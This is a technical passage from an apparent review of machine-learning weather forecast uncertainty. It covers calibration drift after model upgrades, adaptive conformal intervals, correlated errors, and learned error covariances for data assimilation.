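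Simulated weather can supply more cases. The 40-year record holds too few independent cases for training forecasts several weeks ahead, so Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used an AI model to generate about 15,000 years of weather, which took four hours on 96 GPUs. Training on the simulations first and then on real data gave better forecasts than training on real data alone. A variance network trained on the simulations would still need a second stage of training on real forecast errors, because the simulations' differences from reality are not the errors of the operational forecast model. Small differences in the starting state also grew too slowly in the simulations, so a network trained only on them would probably underestimate the variance.

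### A forecasting system that changes

Weather centres regularly upgrade their models. Suppose the old version's pressure forecasts were 1.5 hPa too low, with a scatter of 2 hPa, and the mean network learned to add 1.5 hPa. If the new version has no bias and the same scatter, the corrected forecasts are 1.5 hPa too high, even though the raw forecasts have improved, and coverage of the 90% interval falls to 81%. If instead the upgrade reduces the scatter to 1.6 hPa and leaves the bias unchanged, the old intervals are too wide and contain 96% of outcomes.

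Mariya measured the effect of real upgrades on ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. The 90% intervals came from errors in 2017 and 2018, and the test covered 2019 to 2021, when ECMWF introduced four new versions of its model. For six-hour forecasts, coverage was 88.6% in 2019, 87.9% in 2020 and 86.4% in 2021. If the errors were Gaussian, the 2021 errors were about 10% larger than the intervals allowed for. For forecasts of five to seven days, coverage was slightly above 90%, as expected if the upgrades had improved the longer forecasts.

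This test used ERA5 as the truth. ERA5 comes from one fixed system, so part of the decline at six hours may be a growing mismatch between two sets of analyses. Mariya did not test this explanation. A small neural network that forecast temperature with fixed weights kept its coverage between 89.2% and 90.0% in all three years, which suggests that changes in the climate mattered little over this short period. They could matter more over decades, because a network has to extrapolate when a heatwave is hotter than any in its training data.

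The standard remedy is reforecasts made with the new version, like those in the NCEP archive used for the South Atlantic test. An error-trained network needs only one run per date, so 20 years of daily reforecasts take as many runs as 143 days of a daily 51-member ensemble. However, reforecasts cannot reproduce the errors in today's starting conditions, because fewer satellites observed the atmosphere in earlier years.

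The observing system can also change while the model stays the same. A single-run network learns only the average starting error of its training years, so if a satellite fails, the forecasts become less accurate but the predicted standard deviations do not grow to match. Sacco and colleagues used a fixed set of observations in their data assimilation experiments and name this as a problem to solve before operational use. Adding the number of nearby observations to the inputs would help only if the training data included periods with and without those observations.

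Some methods adapt a correction that was fitted to the old version of the model. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) treats a slight model change as a small disturbance and calculates how the correction's parameters should shift, which avoids much of the reforecasting. It is unclear whether this would work for a network with thousands of weights. Transfer learning starts from the old network and continues training it on the few cases available from the new version. *Hybrid physics-data-driven modeling for sea ice thermodynamics and transfer learning* (2026) applies transfer learning to a sea ice model whose parameters have changed, and suggests that it should work better the more similar the old and new versions are.

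Continual retraining on recent cases lets a network adapt to any kind of change but leaves little training data, which is why the networks with a 40-day window in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* had to be smaller. In Mariya's test, intervals from the last 90 days of errors had 89.4% coverage for one-day forecasts and 87.9% for ten-day forecasts. A short window also lags behind the seasons, because a ten-day forecast can't be checked until ten days later.

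### Widening intervals after misses

*Adaptive conformal prediction* requires no retraining. It adds a padding $c_t$ to both ends of the interval on day $t$ and adjusts the padding as outcomes arrive. For a forecast with lead time $\tau$ and a target miss rate $\alpha$, the rule in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* is

$$c_{t+\tau} = c_{t+\tau-1} + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha),$$

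where $m_t$ is 1 if the interval issued on day $t$ missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the interval by $0.9\eta$ on each side and a success narrows it by $0.1\eta$, so the padding stays level when there is one miss for every nine successes. Summing the rule over $T$ forecasts gives an average miss rate of

$$\alpha + \frac{c_{\text{end}} - c_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,T}.$$

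The second term goes to zero over time for any error distribution and any forecast model, as long as the padding stays within limits.

The step size $\eta$ determines how quickly the intervals recover. Suppose the intervals are calibrated for an error standard deviation of 2 °C and an upgrade raises it to 2.5 °C. Coverage falls to 81%, and the padding has to grow by 0.82 °C. With $\eta = 0.1$ °C, the padding grows by half that amount in about ten weeks, and average coverage in the first year is about 88%. With $\eta = 0.5$ °C, this takes about two weeks, but every miss then widens the interval by 0.45 °C on each side, even if the miss was due to chance.

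The study applied a version of this rule to five-day forecasts from three machine-learned ensembles over 2022–2024, separately for each grid point. Most of the raw 90% intervals for temperature and rain were too narrow. After the correction, average coverage was almost exactly 90%, and the CRPS hardly changed. Coverage improved for extreme temperatures, but only marginally for extreme rain. The guarantee holds for the average over all days, not for extremes. Because the correction pads both sides equally, it also cannot correct a bias or a distribution with a longer tail on one side. Separate corrections for the two ends would probably help with rain.

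For single forecasts, the benefit of adaptive intervals depended on lead time. With ECMWF's high-resolution run, Mariya found that they improved the score for width and misses by about 7% at lead times of up to a day, where the coverage of fixed intervals had drifted. At three to ten days, using separate intervals for each season without any adaptation improved the score by 4 to 5%. A variance network already receives the date or a map that reflects the season, so adaptation would probably add most at short lead times and after upgrades. The version Mariya used never gives an interval wider than the largest error in the calibration years, so it cannot fully adjust to unprecedented errors.

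### Errors that go together

The error variance of a quantity that combines several places depends on the correlations between the errors as well as their standard deviations. If the errors at two places each have a standard deviation of 1 hPa and their correlation is 0.8, the variance of their average is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.9 hPa², and the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 hPa².

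| Quantity | Standard deviation with correlation 0.8 | Standard deviation if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two places | 0.95 hPa | 0.71 hPa |
| Difference between them | 0.63 hPa | 1.41 hPa |

When errors at different places are positively correlated, assuming they are independent underestimates the uncertainty of an average over those places and overestimates the uncertainty of a difference between two of them. This affects an electricity company that needs the average temperature of a region, and a forecaster who estimates wind from the pressure difference between two places. The effect on averages grows with the number of places. For 100 places, if each error has a standard deviation of 1 and the average correlation is 0.3, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.55, against 0.10 for independent errors.

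Mariya shows that, with coverage near 90% in each grid cell over time, the fraction of the globe inside the intervals varied from day to day, with a variance roughly 3 to 10 times what independent errors would give. On one day in twenty, the 90% intervals contained at most 86 to 88% of the globe. Misses also clustered in time. In the neural network's one-day forecasts, a cell whose interval missed had a 20% chance of missing again the next day, and in its ten-day forecasts the chance was 44%. Shuffling the days reduced both to about 11%.

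Most of the excess variation came from days on which errors were large over much of the globe. Dividing each day's errors by their global average removed 81 to 92% of it for the neural network's forecasts and 93 to 98% for ECMWF's. That average can be computed only after the outcomes are known. Predicting it from the season and earlier errors improved the score for width and misses by at most 0.6%. The prediction did not use the day's weather, which is the main input of a variance network. Such a network might therefore do better, but nobody has tested one in this way.

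A forecaster can add correlations after estimating the separate distributions. *Ensemble copula coupling* draws values from the corrected distribution at each place and arranges them in the same order as the members of an ensemble. If member 7 is the warmest in Paris and the second warmest in Brussels, the new member 7 receives the highest value drawn for Paris and the second highest for Brussels. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* notes that operational systems commonly include this method. Ensemble copula coupling needs an ensemble, which a centre with a single run does not have. The *Schaake shuffle* takes the order from past observed days instead, so its correlations do not depend on the current weather unless the forecaster picks similar days.

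### Covariances in data assimilation

Correlations matter most when a centre combines a forecast with new observations. The analysis is

$$x^a = x^f + K\,(y - Hx^f), \qquad K = PH^{\top}(HPH^{\top} + R)^{-1},$$

where $x^f$ is the short forecast, $y$ the observations, $H$ the operation that picks out or converts the observed quantities, and $R$ the covariance matrix of the observation errors. The forecast error covariance matrix $P$ has the error variances on its diagonal and the covariances between places elsewhere.

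Suppose that only the first of the same two places has a barometer, with an observation error of 0.8 hPa. If the barometer reads 2 hPa higher than the forecast, the analysis rises by 2 × 1/1.64 = 1.2 hPa at the first place and by 2 × 0.8/1.64 = 1.0 hPa at the second. The error standard deviation at the second place falls from 1 to 0.78 hPa. If a network supplies only the two variances, the analysis treats the covariance as zero, and the observation changes nothing at the second place. Since most places have no instrument for most variables, a system without covariances wastes much of the information in its observations.

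Sacco, Pulido and colleagues (2024), in *On-line machine-learning forecast uncertainty estimation for sequential data assimilation*, the journal version of their work on training targets, trained a network to estimate $P$ from a single forecast and the analysis it started from. The target is the *outer product* of the error vector with itself, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$. For errors of 2 and −1 hPa it is

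$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A single outer product is a very poor estimate of $P$, because it always implies a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. But its expected value is $P$, so minimizing the squared difference between the network's matrix and the outer product trains the network toward $P$, just as the squared-error variance loss trains it toward the variance for one variable.

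The multivariate version of the likelihood loss is $\log\det P + \varepsilon^{\top}P^{-1}\varepsilon$. The network usually outputs a lower-triangular matrix $L$ and sets $P = LL^{\top}$, the *Cholesky* form, which guarantees that no combination of variables has a negative variance. In preliminary experiments with about 100 variables, Sacco and colleagues found that covariances learned this way caused serious numerical instability in the assimilation cycle. The inverse may be responsible, since it becomes very large if the network gives even one combination of variables too small a variance. The squared-error loss needs no inverse, but it does not prevent impossible matrices, such as one with variances of 1 and a covariance of 1.2.

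For 100 variables, $P$ has 100 variances and 4,950 distinct covariances. Errors far apart in the Lorenz '96 ring are almost unrelated, so the network estimated only the variances and the covariances up to five positions apart, which makes 600 numbers. It had three convolutional layers. One cycle of the hybrid filter then works as follows:

1. Run a single forecast from the previous analysis.
2. Feed the forecast and that analysis to the network, which returns $P$.
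3. Combine the forecast with the new observations using the formula for $x^a$.
4. Start the next forecast from the result.

The filter stayed stable throughout the test. With 8, 40 and 100 variables, its analysis error was close to that of a conventional ensemble Kalman filter with 50 or 100 members, and significantly lower than that of one with five members, even though Sacco and colleagues had tuned the five-member ensemble.

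The covariances mattered in this system, which had observations at every second position. The analysis error was 0.404 when the network estimated only variances and covariances between direct neighbours. Estimating covariances up to seven positions apart reduced it by 8%, to 0.373, and most of this reduction came from the first few added distances. Covariances two positions apart improved the analysis of only the observed variables, because they connect one observed position to another.

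Finding settings that kept the cycle stable was harder than getting the training to converge. A fault in the estimate can also feed back on itself. If the variances are too small, the analysis relies too much on the forecast and the errors grow. A network that receives only the forecast has no direct sign of the problem. The explicit formula for $K$ is also hard to use for real weather, because $P$ has about 500 billion distinct entries for one variable on a global 0.25° map. Sacco and colleagues suggest computing the analysis in small regions.

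### Recent joint estimates

The Cholesky form can work well with fewer variables. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) trained a network with about 28,000 parameters to forecast temperature, humidity, wind speed, station pressure and sea level pressure together at 96 Korean stations, from 1 to 48 hours ahead. The network uses only station observations and outputs the mean and full covariance of the five variables. Training takes about two minutes on one processor thread.

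Their main finding is that the smallest value allowed on the diagonal of $L$, the equivalent of the minimum variance in a one-variable network, made the network overestimate the variance of the difference between station pressure and sea level pressure. The two pressures at the same place rise and fall almost exactly together, but the limit kept the network from giving sea level pressure a standard deviation below about 0.4 hPa, even when the other variables nearly determined it. One hour ahead, the predicted variance of the difference was 10.5 times the actual mean squared error.

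Lowering the limit to a tenth of its value improved the likelihood but made the forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind speed 1 to 2% worse. Having the network predict station pressure and the pressure difference, instead of the two pressures, worked better. With the limit unchanged, the CRPS for the difference fell by 40 to 67%, depending on lead time, and the predicted variance was 1.0 to 1.3 times the actual squared error. A network that predicts a full covariance should therefore use variables that are not nearly copies of each other.

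Yi and Seo also replaced the learned correlations with a fixed correlation matrix. This made the CRPS of the pressure difference 11 to 25% worse, so letting the correlations vary with the situation helped. For a combination of hot and dry weather that occurred about 0.5% of the time, the learned correlations did not improve the probabilities and made them slightly worse at most lead times. A Gaussian correlation mostly reflects ordinary days, and the variables may be related differently in extreme heat.

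Other groups keep a small ensemble and correct its covariance. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling High-Accuracy Data Assimilation with Limited Ensembles via Machine Learning-Based Covariance Correction*, trained a network to predict the difference between the covariance matrix of a few members and that of 100 members. In a chaotic system with three variables, the correction brought a three-member filter about ten times closer to the 100-member analysis. The method also worked with ten members in a 40-variable system. Like a network trained on ensemble spread, it removes sampling noise but not model error that all members share.

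Errors can be non-Gaussian even when their covariance is correct. *Improving Ensemble Filters with Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the linear formula for the analysis with a learned one that uses the observations to move the forecast ensemble members step by step. The resulting distribution can therefore have two peaks or a long tail. On Lorenz '96 and two simulated fluid-like systems, the method had lower errors and CRPS than tuned conventional filters. But it needs an ensemble in every cycle, which the single-run method was meant to avoid.
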